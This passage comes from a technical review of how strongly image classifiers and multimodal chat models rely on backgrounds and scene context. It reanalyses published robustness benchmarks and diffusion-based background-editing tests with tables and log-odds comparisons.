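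By the same attribution method, the background caused 15.6% of this model's errors on the new backgrounds, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The share rose to 33.9% when the researchers generated more scenery around the object, making it smaller in the image. People and networks both need context more when an object is small, so part of this increase is sensible.

*Concept Regions Matter* reports results for 18 models, including SigLIP models, which are CLIP variants trained with a different loss. The table leaves out the edits that made little difference to the background-driven share. The "share of pictures" is the published share of errors multiplied by the error rate.

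| Model (input size in pixels) | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Share of pictures | Share of errors, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (224) | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (224) | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14 (224) | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14 (336) | OpenAI | 57.6% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 28.4% |
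| ViT-L/14 (224) | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 (224) | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 (224) | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/32 (256) | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (224) | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14 (224) | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 (224) | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4% | 29.6% |
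| ViT-H/14 (224) | DFN-5B | 63.2% | 16.2% | 6.0% | 29.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (378) | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP B/16 (256) | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP2 B/32 (256) | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 (384) | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 (512) | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP2 SO/14 (224) | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 42.3% |

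All 18 models in the table are CLIP or SigLIP models, so it cannot show how they compare with ImageNet classifiers. It can help explain why some CLIP models rely on backgrounds more than others.

There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models trained on curated data such as DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds. Among the ViT-L/14 models with the standard input size, the share of errors caused by backgrounds was 15.7% for the models trained on the two curated datasets and about 17% for those trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data. With small objects, OpenAI's model did as well as the one trained on DataComp-1B. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the one trained on DataComp-1B had a higher share than OpenAI's (23.6% compared with 14.0%).

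Smaller patches don't consistently reduce background reliance either, as the researchers also conclude. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches cut the share sharply for the models trained on DataComp-1B and for SigLIP2. For OpenAI's models, the share was slightly higher with the smaller patches on the new backgrounds and in seven of the eight sets of pictures the researchers compared. Smaller patches helped OpenAI's models only with small objects.

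### Larger CLIP models and more web data

Wang and colleagues concluded from their CounterAnimal results that larger CLIP models are more robust, and that better training data improves robustness but more data does not necessarily do so. These conclusions hold for the number of additional errors, but much less clearly for how much weight a model gives the background.

The clearest series is five models trained on LAION-2B. The table gives their accuracies with the single phrase, then log-odds differences for the single phrase and for the 80 phrases, both calculated from the published accuracies.

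| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Log-odds difference, one phrase | Log-odds difference, 80 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.75 | – |

From the smallest model to the largest, the drop roughly halves, from 20.0 to 10.6 points, but the log-odds difference falls only from 0.88 to 0.75. Each log-odds difference has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so this fall is not certain. With 80 phrases, the drop shrinks from 15.9 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.0 for ViT-G/14, while the log-odds difference stays at about 0.7. (The published figures for ViT-bigG/14 are identical for both sets of phrases, probably by mistake, so the last column omits them.)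 Better recognition of the animals therefore explains most of the improvement. In COVAR, the share of errors driven by backgrounds also hardly changed from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14.

OpenAI's CLIP models show no consistent trend with size. The log-odds difference fell from 0.95 to 0.70 between the smallest and largest convolutional models. It rose from 0.73 to 0.90 between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, although the drop in points became slightly smaller.

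Training on five times as much data of the same kind made little difference. With LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, the drop fell from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. In log-odds, both drops shrank by about 0.04. The drop shrank more with a larger increase in data, from 21.7 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on 140 million images from DataComp-1B to 16.1 for one trained on the full collection. But the second model also trained for longer, and in log-odds the drop shrank only from 0.89 to 0.82.

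Filtered data considerably reduced the drop in points. For ViT-L/14, the drop was 16.0 points with LAION-2B, 10.2 with DFN-2B and 9.4 with DataComp-1B. The log-odds differences, in the same order, were 0.86, 0.86 and 0.74. So DFN-2B seems to have helped only by making the model better at recognising animals, while DataComp-1B may also have reduced the weight of the background.

### Does matching images with captions make a difference?

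Wang and colleagues present a theorem on why a CLIP model would learn to use the background, even though captions can mention both an object and its surroundings and so might teach the network to separate them. The theorem covers a much simplified version of CLIP with linear networks and a simplified loss. Each image has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two features. The object feature is a random number with mean y and standard deviation σ. The background feature has mean μa and standard deviation τ, where a is 1 or −1 and equals y with probability p.

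The theorem makes three main assumptions. The background agrees with the label in nearly all training images, so p is close to 1. The background feature is stronger and less noisy than the object feature, with μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2 and τ < σ. And the images and captions have at least about as many dimensions as there are training pairs, so the model is flexible enough to fit its training data very closely. The error rate on images with a conflicting background is then almost certainly at least about

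1 − Φ(κ), with κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²),

where Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of κ. Under the assumptions κ is about zero or negative, so the model misclassifies at least about half of these images, no better than guessing between the two labels. With σ = 1, τ = 0.5, μ = 2 and p very close to 1, κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%. On matching backgrounds, a similar formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

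The theorem's assumptions nearly guarantee its result, because most training methods would favour the background if it were a stronger and cleaner signal than the object and almost never wrong. The theorem shows that matching images with captions does not prevent this, but it does not compare CLIP with supervised training, so it cannot explain why CLIP models did worse on CounterAnimal.

Wang and colleagues compared contrastive training on captions with ordinary supervised training in two experiments. They first fine-tuned CLIP models on objects from nine classes against coloured backgrounds, with the same colour in 80% of each class's training images. Training with captions did not make the models more robust to changed colours than supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour. In the second experiment, they trained on coloured handwritten digits and replaced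 CLIP's text network with perfect descriptions of the images, in case poor language understanding was the problem. The two methods again did about equally well. With ten classes and a colour that matched the label 90% of the time, accuracy on the first two classes when the colours were reversed was 48.0% with contrastive training and 52.1% with supervised training, each with an uncertainty of more than five points.

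If the training objective makes so little difference, any remaining difference in background reliance between CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers more likely comes from their training images.

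## Which helps more: larger models, more data or better data?

None of the three reliably makes a model less dependent on the background. In a 2026 comparison of 194 public vision-language models (CLIP and its relatives), accuracy on images that pair an object with a misleading background rose with the amount of training data but hardly with model size. However, larger models usually train on more data, and the effect of changing only one factor varies between model families. Chat models that accept images still rely on the scene, especially when asked about an object that is missing or hard to see.

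### Two misleading cues at once

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, used the 194 models zero-shot on three tests. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training sets contain 13 million to 12.8 billion images. One test was ordinary ImageNet classification. In another, CelebA, the models classified whether a celebrity's hair was blond. Gender is the spurious cue in this test, because few of the blond people in the dataset are men.

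UrbanCars is the only one of the three that varies the scenery. Each picture is a composite of a car, a second object and a scene. The model has to classify the car as urban (compact, sports car or sedan) or country (truck, jeep or pickup). The scene is either a city or the countryside, and the second object is typical of one or the other, such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight combinations of car, object and scene. A pickup next to a traffic light on a city street is hard to classify because both the street and the traffic light suggest an urban car. The score is worst-group accuracy, as on Waterbirds.

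The table shows how closely each factor follows the results across all models, as rank correlations.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on it.

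Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect measure of background reliance, because a model that chooses between two answers may be biased towards one of them regardless of the image. Suppose the car contributes 1.5 to the log-odds of the right answer. A model that doesn't use the context and has no bias is right 81.8% of the time in every group. With a bias of 1 towards "urban", the same model correctly classifies 92.4% of the urban cars but only 62.2% of the country cars. An unbiased model that gives the two misleading cues a combined weight of 1 also scores 62.2% in its worst group, so the published scores can't distinguish between these two models.

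The wording of the class descriptions can change such preferences. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with the 80 phrasings that researchers use for ImageNet, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, so size no longer looked irrelevant. The correlation with the amount of data remained stronger, rising from 0.41 to 0.49.

They also calculated the correlations separately according to which cues were misleading.

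| Misleading cues | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| scenery only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| second object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models become better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context fits. The figures support this for the second object but show little sign of it for the scenery, since larger models did better with misleading scenery almost as consistently as with matching scenery. More training data went with higher accuracy in all four cases. That could mean that the models used the context less, or only that they recognised cars better everywhere. Rank correlations show which models do better but not by how much, so they can't show which explanation is right.

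### Larger models with the same training data

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within 11 groups, each with the same model family, training data, input size and patch size. Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars they were 4.2 points worse on average, doing better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one. CLIPA in the table is a way of training CLIP models with less compute.

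| Family and training data | Input (pixels) | UrbanCars worst group, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8% → 48.8% → 70.0% → 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | 48.0% → 26.8% → 55.6% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | 46.1% → 52.0% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | 76.8% → 31.2% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8% → 79.2% → 58.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | 58.4% → 78.4% → 58.4% |
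| SigLIP, WebLI | 256 | 61.6% → 36.8% |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 384 | 67.2% → 56.8% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI | 256 | 82.4% → 34.4% → 50.4% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI | 384 | 78.4% → 38.4% → 73.6% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI | 512 | 77.6% → 52.0% |

The average decline comes from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models. The larger model was 14.9 points worse on average in their nine comparisons, but 1.5 points better in the other 17. Scores also rise and fall within a group. The LAION-2B models go from 72.8% down to 48.8% and back up to 70.0%, which a steady effect of size would not produce. Most scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests about 125 images per combination and a standard error of roughly 4 points, so chance explains only the smaller changes. Differences in how strongly each model prefers one type of car seem a more likely cause of the larger ones.

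The comparison is therefore good evidence that using a larger model does not reliably prevent errors from misleading context, but weak evidence that size does harm. On CounterAnimal and COVAR, too, larger CLIP models made fewer errors without clearly relying less on the background.

### More images or better images

Separating the effect of data from that of model size requires comparing the same model across different training sets. The next table makes this comparison for two CLIP transformers that differ only in patch width, using Sarridis and colleagues' worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars.

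| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M (curated) | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| DataComp-1B (curated) | 61.2% | 70.4% |

Training on five times as many LAION images raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 14 points but ViT-B/16's by less than one. The extra data may have made up for ViT-B/32's coarser patches. In six of seven matched comparisons, models with 32-pixel patches scored lower on this test than models with 16-pixel patches. The choice of images can matter as much as their number. MetaCLIP-400M is the same size as OpenAI's collection and was meant to reproduce its make-up, but the ViT-B/16 models trained on them differ in accuracy by 20 points.

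Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points at a comparable scale. This figure comes from comparing models trained on DFNDR-2B, a strictly filtered collection, which average 78.7%, with models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which average 54.1%. The researchers attribute the whole difference to curation, but the two averages cover different architectures. DFNDR-2B comes from the developers of MobileCLIP2, a family of small models that averages 80.1% on UrbanCars. Other features of MobileCLIP2's training may explain part of that result.

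Other pairs of collections differ much less. Models trained on the filtered DFN-2B average 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both average 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models are far more accurate on ImageNet (77.3% vs. 54.0%) and on CelebA's worst group (81.1% vs. 52.7%). These averages also mix architectures, but these pairs are at least as comparable as the pair with the 25-point difference.

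CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself be filtered. A 2025 scaling study lists a MetaCLIP collection of 2.5 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and this appears to be the same data. MetaCLIP selects images by matching their captions against a list of concepts. If the collections are the same, the 25-point gap is between two datasets curated in different ways.

### Plain backgrounds and other distortions

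By contrast, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) linked model size to a larger gain in robustness than the amount of data. The study tested 36 models, including supervised, self-supervised and CLIP models, on ImageNet photographs altered in various ways. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified photographs that a model gets wrong after the alteration. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average for ten times as many training images, and 13.4 points lower for ten times as many parameters.

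Each of these figures ignores the other factor, although the larger models had usually trained on more images (the correlation between the two was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they obtained

attack success rate = 137.67 − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images).

By this formula, ten times the data lowers the rate by only half a point. One reason is that the most robust model, the largest DINOv2, trained on just 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models came close to its result with about 155 times as many. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, which a formula with two variables can't account for.

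Little of this concerns backgrounds. The average covers six kinds of alteration, each with equal weight:

- changes in colour, contrast or brightness
- circles, diamonds and similar patterns over the picture
- a more flexible set of geometric patterns
- noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects
- objects cut out and placed on a black background or one of two kinds of noise

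Only the cut-out objects test the use of context, and that test uses just 2,055 photographs, so the coefficients of 3.2 and 13.4 mostly reflect patterns, damage and artistic style. The cut-outs also show only how much a model needs the original background, not how easily a conflicting one misleads it.

The results for cut-out objects include some closely matched models. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, going from 400 million to 2.5 billion MetaCLIP images lowered the attack success rate from 20.5% to 19.0% on black backgrounds and from 27.5% to 24.0% on the harder kind of noise. The same architecture trained on DFN-2B, which has slightly fewer images than the larger MetaCLIP set, had rates of 16.4% and 21.4%. Changing the dataset had about as much effect as using six times as many images, and neither effect was large.

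Extra labelled data had a stronger but uneven effect on BEiTv2, a self-supervised transformer. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k, rather than on ImageNet-1k alone, cut the rate on the harder noise from 61.1% to 23.9%, but the rate on black backgrounds rose slightly, from 9.8% to 10.8%. The model more likely learned to cope with unfamiliar textures than to recognise objects without scenery, which should have improved both rates.

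### Changing only the training objective

Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) asked in *LeVLJEPA* whether a model can learn from captions without CLIP's comparisons between images and wrong captions. They trained three models that differed only in their training objective, with the same image network (ViT-B/16), the same 92 million image-caption pairs and the same number of training examples. Two of the models used contrastive losses, one from CLIP and the other from SigLIP, whose loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as right or wrong.

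The new method, LeVLJEPA, predicts one half of a pair from the other. If vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents image i and tᵢ the list for its caption, the main part of the loss is

L = (1/B) Σᵢ ( ‖h(vᵢ) − tᵢ‖² + ‖g(tᵢ) − vᵢ‖² ),

where B is the number of pairs in a batch, and h and g are small networks that make the predictions. During training, each prediction treats its target as fixed. Otherwise the two networks could make the task easier by keeping only what images and captions have in common, and captions leave out most visual detail. A further term keeps the representations spread out evenly in all directions, so that the networks can't give every picture the same numbers.

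Kuhn and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on unedited ImageNet-9 photographs and tested it on the composites. The last two columns below come from the accuracies they measured.

| Objective | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 | 0.85 |
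| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 | 0.94 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds because its accuracy falls least from Original to Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, compared with 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for CLIP). That drop includes the damage from cutting and pasting objects, which the background gap excludes by using Mixed-Same as the baseline. LeVLJEPA's background gap of 11.3 points lies between those of the other two models. Its log-odds difference is the largest, but the three are practically equal given a standard error of about 0.07 for each model. LeVLJEPA recognises the pasted objects better on any background, but there is no sign that it relies less on the background.

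The training objective made more difference when the image networks supplied the input to small chat models. Kuhn and colleagues connected each network to a chat model and trained only the link between them. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, LeVLJEPA's accuracy was 75.0% with one chat model, compared with 71.5% for CLIP and 70.4% for SigLIP. With another chat model, the order was the same, but LeVLJEPA led CLIP by only about one point, less than the variation between training runs.

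### How a scene leads a chat model to report an absent object

A chat model that answers "Is there a mouse in the picture?" can combine the visual evidence with how often mice appear in such scenes, much as a classifier combines object and background. Suppose four out of five photographs of a desk with a keyboard and monitor include a mouse, so the scene gives odds of 4 to 1 for "yes". A clear view of a desk without a mouse would outweigh those odds, but if the desk is small and cluttered, the visual evidence may favor "no" by only 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 for "yes", and the model wrongly reports a mouse.

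The same calculation makes a model overlook objects that don't belong in a scene. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a train in an office and also reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. They add that training often rewards right answers but not admitting doubt, so a model learns to guess from the scene.

The first test used 50 questions from POPE, changing the object in each question but keeping the photograph and the correct answer. For example, a question about a bat on a baseball field became a question about a vehicle in the same picture. Four models' F1 scores, which fall when a model misses objects or reports absent ones, dropped from between 96 and 100 on the original questions to between 58 and 61 on the new ones. The new objects may have been smaller or less distinct, so the scene may not account for the whole drop.

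For the full test, Li and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, without the picture, and kept smaller objects that it didn't predict. To find tempting absent objects, they used CLIP to rank missing objects by how well they matched a similar photograph. The table gives results for four of the 18 chat models.

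| Model | F1 score | Unexpected objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.6 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 29% | 11% |
| InternVL3-9B | 76.9 | 28% | 18% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 74.8 | 18% | 31% |

The better models missed objects more often than they invented them. GPT-5 may be at a disadvantage because the test's unexpected objects were selected using its own expectations. Object size explains only part of why unexpected objects were harder to find. GPT-5 found 84% of the large unexpected objects and 68% of the small ones, compared with 94% and 78% of the large and small objects in POPE.

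### Newer chat models and the share of misleading questions

Many tests of chat models contain few questions on which the scene suggests the wrong answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* counts these misleading questions in several tests, defining them as questions about an absent object when at least two objects that usually appear with it are present. They make up between 1% and 9% of POPE, depending on the version. About half of the questions in DASH-B are about absent objects, but it was built by searching the web for images that caused two particular models, PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT, to report things that weren't there, and other models may have different weaknesses.

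Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured reliance on the scene directly in 40 open models. They digitally erased an object from a photograph, left its usual companions in place and asked whether the object was there. They then asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Reliance is the difference between the two error rates:

R = P(wrong | erased object) − P(wrong | unrelated absent object).

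Subtracting the second rate removes the effect of a general tendency to answer "yes", along with any damage from the editing. A model's predicted error rate on a new collection is then its error rate on ordinary questions plus its reliance, R, times the share of misleading questions. A model with 5% ordinary errors and a reliance of 0.30 would make fewer errors than one with 10% and 0.10 as long as fewer than a quarter of the questions mislead. If 80% of the questions mislead, the first model would have an error rate of 29% and the second 18%.

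Differences of this size occur in real models. InternVL3-14B made the fewest errors on ordinary questions among 21 candidates, but its reliance was 0.21 higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model half its size. On photographs from the OpenImages collection, when 80% of the questions were misleading, the larger model was wrong 31.2% of the time and the smaller one 18.4%. After Mohammad and Younis removed questions with wrong labels, the rates were 21.4% and 9.1%. The larger model was therefore no safer, although the two come from different developers and differ in more than size.

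The image collection used for testing affects the error rate as much as the model does. When 80% of the questions were misleading, the 21 models averaged 28.7% errors on OpenImages and 26.4% on Objects365, but only 7.8% on COCO. Mohammad and Younis mention that the models may have been trained on COCO's photographs, but they do not test this.

Nine of the 40 models date from 2026, including three versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' reliance on backgrounds predicted how often they reported absent objects on DASH-B, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Their general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor, at 0.98, and reliance added nothing after accounting for it. The scene had a clearer effect on unedited COCO photographs, where reliance among 18 older models had a correlation of 0.78 with false reports, and 0.77 after accounting for the tendency to say "yes".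 Neither study covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and the GPT-5 version in ORIC dates from August 2025.

Chat models can be much less sensitive to the background when the object is in plain view. Mohammad and Younis tested ten of them on Waterbirds, and swapping the land or water behind the bird barely changed their accuracy. Misleading text in the picture influenced some of them far more.

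A small amount of well-chosen training data can make a model less likely to report objects that aren't there. Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions about other photographs, rewarding it for correct answers. The share of absent objects it reported as present fell from 15% to 10%, while the share of unexpected objects it missed went from 25% to 24%. Asking the original model to reason step by step lowered its F1 score by about one point.

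## What happens when image generators replace the background?

Nearly all tested models lose accuracy when an image generator replaces the background, and larger models usually lose fewer points. Part of the loss comes from the generator, which can damage the object or draw parts of it into the new scenery, and part comes from how researchers chose the pictures. These tests don't clearly show that models trained on web images rely less on backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers. The results are already dated, because four of the five test sets below are from 2023 and 2024, and the fifth, from 2025, mostly covers models of the same age.

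### How a diffusion model repaints a background

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. To train one, a program adds random noise ε to a photograph x₀,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

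Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used such a model to change only the background:

1. The program adds noise to the whole photograph, up to step 50.
2. The network predicts the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean picture. A guiding score pushes the next version towards a chosen property, such as busier textures.
3. The program removes a little noise, which gives a new version *b* of the whole picture.
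4. It adds a matching amount of noise to the original photograph, which gives *o*, and combines the two as m · o + (1 − m) · b. The mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Blending during diffusion takes the object's pixels from the original photograph, as pasting does. But pasting joins two finished pictures, while in blending the network processes the object and background together at every step and can fit one to the other. Li and colleagues compared both methods on resized objects using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two collections of images have more similar statistics. The distance was 50.64 for pasting and 32.59 for blending.

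The other four test sets use Stable Diffusion, a generator that works on a compressed version of the picture and follows a text prompt. At each step, its network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + λ · (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)).

A typical value of λ is 7.5. Decompressing the finished picture can slightly alter the object even where a mask covers it.

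### Repainting the scenery around animals

ImageNet-E contains 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 ImageNet classes, each with 11 edits of the background or of the object's size, position or direction. One of the background edits adds noise and removes it again without guidance, which should change nothing. This edit lowered the accuracy of most ImageNet classifiers by one or two points, but it lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot CLIP model by 4.9.

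Li and colleagues report how far each model's accuracy falls from its accuracy on unedited photographs. The table instead measures the drop from accuracy on images regenerated with an edit meant to change nothing, which excludes the accuracy lost to regeneration itself. The random backgrounds come from other ImageNet photographs.

| Model | Unedited | Regenerated | Random background | Drop (points) | Log-odds difference |
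|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 79.4% | 11.4 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.0% | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.5 | 1.01 |
| ViT-S | 94.1% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 12.2 | 1.18 |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 94.6% | 84.4% | 10.2 | 1.17 |
| Swin-S | 96.2% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 8.2 | 1.07 |
| Swin-B | 96.0% | 95.2% | 87.7% | 7.5 | 1.02 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 94.6% | 88.1% | 6.5 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% | 5.4 | 0.87 |
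| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0% | 75.1% | 59.9% | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 93.7% | 91.5% | 75.5% | 16.0 | 1.25 |

In three of the four families of ImageNet classifiers, the larger model lost fewer points. The log-odds differences, however, hardly change with size (each has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.09), so there is no sign that the larger models gave the background less weight.

Zero-shot CLIP lost more points than any model except its fine-tuned version, but it has the smallest log-odds difference. That difference is sensitive to errors unrelated to the background. If CLIP misclassified a fifth of the photographs on any background because it linked their class names to the wrong meanings, its difference on the rest would be 1.64, the largest in the table. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes most such errors, and the fine-tuned model's difference of 1.25 is close to the 1.17 of ViT-B,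 an ImageNet classifier of the same design.

Shrinking the animal lowered accuracy more than replacing the background. Compared with unedited photographs, ResNet-50 lost 13.3 points on random backgrounds and 21.3 points when the background was kept but the animal filled only 5% of the picture. Moving the shrunken animal to a random position increased the loss to 26.5 points. ConvNeXt-B lost 6.0, 9.5 and 12.4 points on the same three edits.

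Simplifying the background texture also lowered accuracy in every model Li and colleagues tested, by 3.8 to 11.6 points, although they had expected simpler backgrounds to make animals easier to recognise. The change may have removed cues that the networks used, or the altered pictures may have been unlike the ones they were trained on.

Training a ResNet-50 with random backgrounds behind some of the objects raised its ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.0% and its average accuracy on ImageNet-E from 83.7% to 85.0%. Both gains are about 0.1 in log-odds, so the network seems to have improved in general without becoming especially robust to the edits.

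### When the generator changes the object

A generator can also edit a picture without a mask. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one program to caption each photograph and a language model to change one detail of the caption. The detail could be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. Stable Diffusion then redrew the whole picture to fit the new caption, reusing information from the original to keep the layout similar. The photographs came from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context.

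As a control, Prabhu and colleagues passed the photographs through the generator with their captions unchanged, and accuracy stayed within half a point of accuracy on the originals. The drops below are measured from that control and cover all five kinds of edit.

| Model | Caption unchanged | Caption edited | Drop (points) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 74.0% | 5.9 | 0.33 |
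| ViT-B | 85.4% | 79.0% | 6.4 | 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.2% | 81.2% | 4.1 | 0.29 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 55.9% | 48.3% | 7.6 | 0.31 |

Each log-odds difference has a standard error of at least 0.1, so the models do not clearly differ. CLIP's accuracy fell by the most points, but it was also the lowest to begin with.

The control cannot detect damage that occurs only when the caption changes. Suppose an edit moves a polar bear from snow to a meadow, and the generator also darkens its fur, because most bears in meadows in the training data were brown. If a classifier then labels the image "brown bear", the test counts this as an error caused by the background, although the classifier may have relied only on the fur. A mask would keep the fur white, but it would also keep the snowfield's bluish light on the bear, which might look odd in the meadow.

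Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, found that LANCE can damage the objects in the photographs it edits. Editing 1,000 photographs with LANCE lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 97.7% to 85.4%. When they masked the backgrounds so that only the objects remained visible, average accuracy was 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the edited versions. The new backgrounds cannot explain this difference because they were hidden, so the generator must have redrawn the objects or moved them partly outside the mask.

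Damage to the objects accounts for 0.76 of the total fall of 1.99 in log-odds on unmasked pictures. The backgrounds may account for the rest, but the starting accuracy of 97.7% was also artificially high because Malik and colleagues had chosen photographs that these same classifiers recognised.

Human ratings also suggest that some of LANCE's edits change the labelled object. Fifteen people judged 50 of the edited pictures, and on average they found the original label still plausible for 95% of them, and for 93% of the background edits. One edit to a picture labelled "space bar" turned a typewriter into a stapler. If 5% of the pictures no longer show the labelled object, that alone could lower the accuracy of a model that scores 80% by about 4 points, which is most of the drop that Prabhu and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

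### When the object leaks into the background

Malik and colleagues built their own test set by using a segmentation program to make a mask of the object in each photograph, then repainting everything outside it with a version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing regions. The set has 5,505 photographs from 582 ImageNet classes. The prompt is the class name, an automatic caption of the original photograph, or a request for a coloured or textured background.

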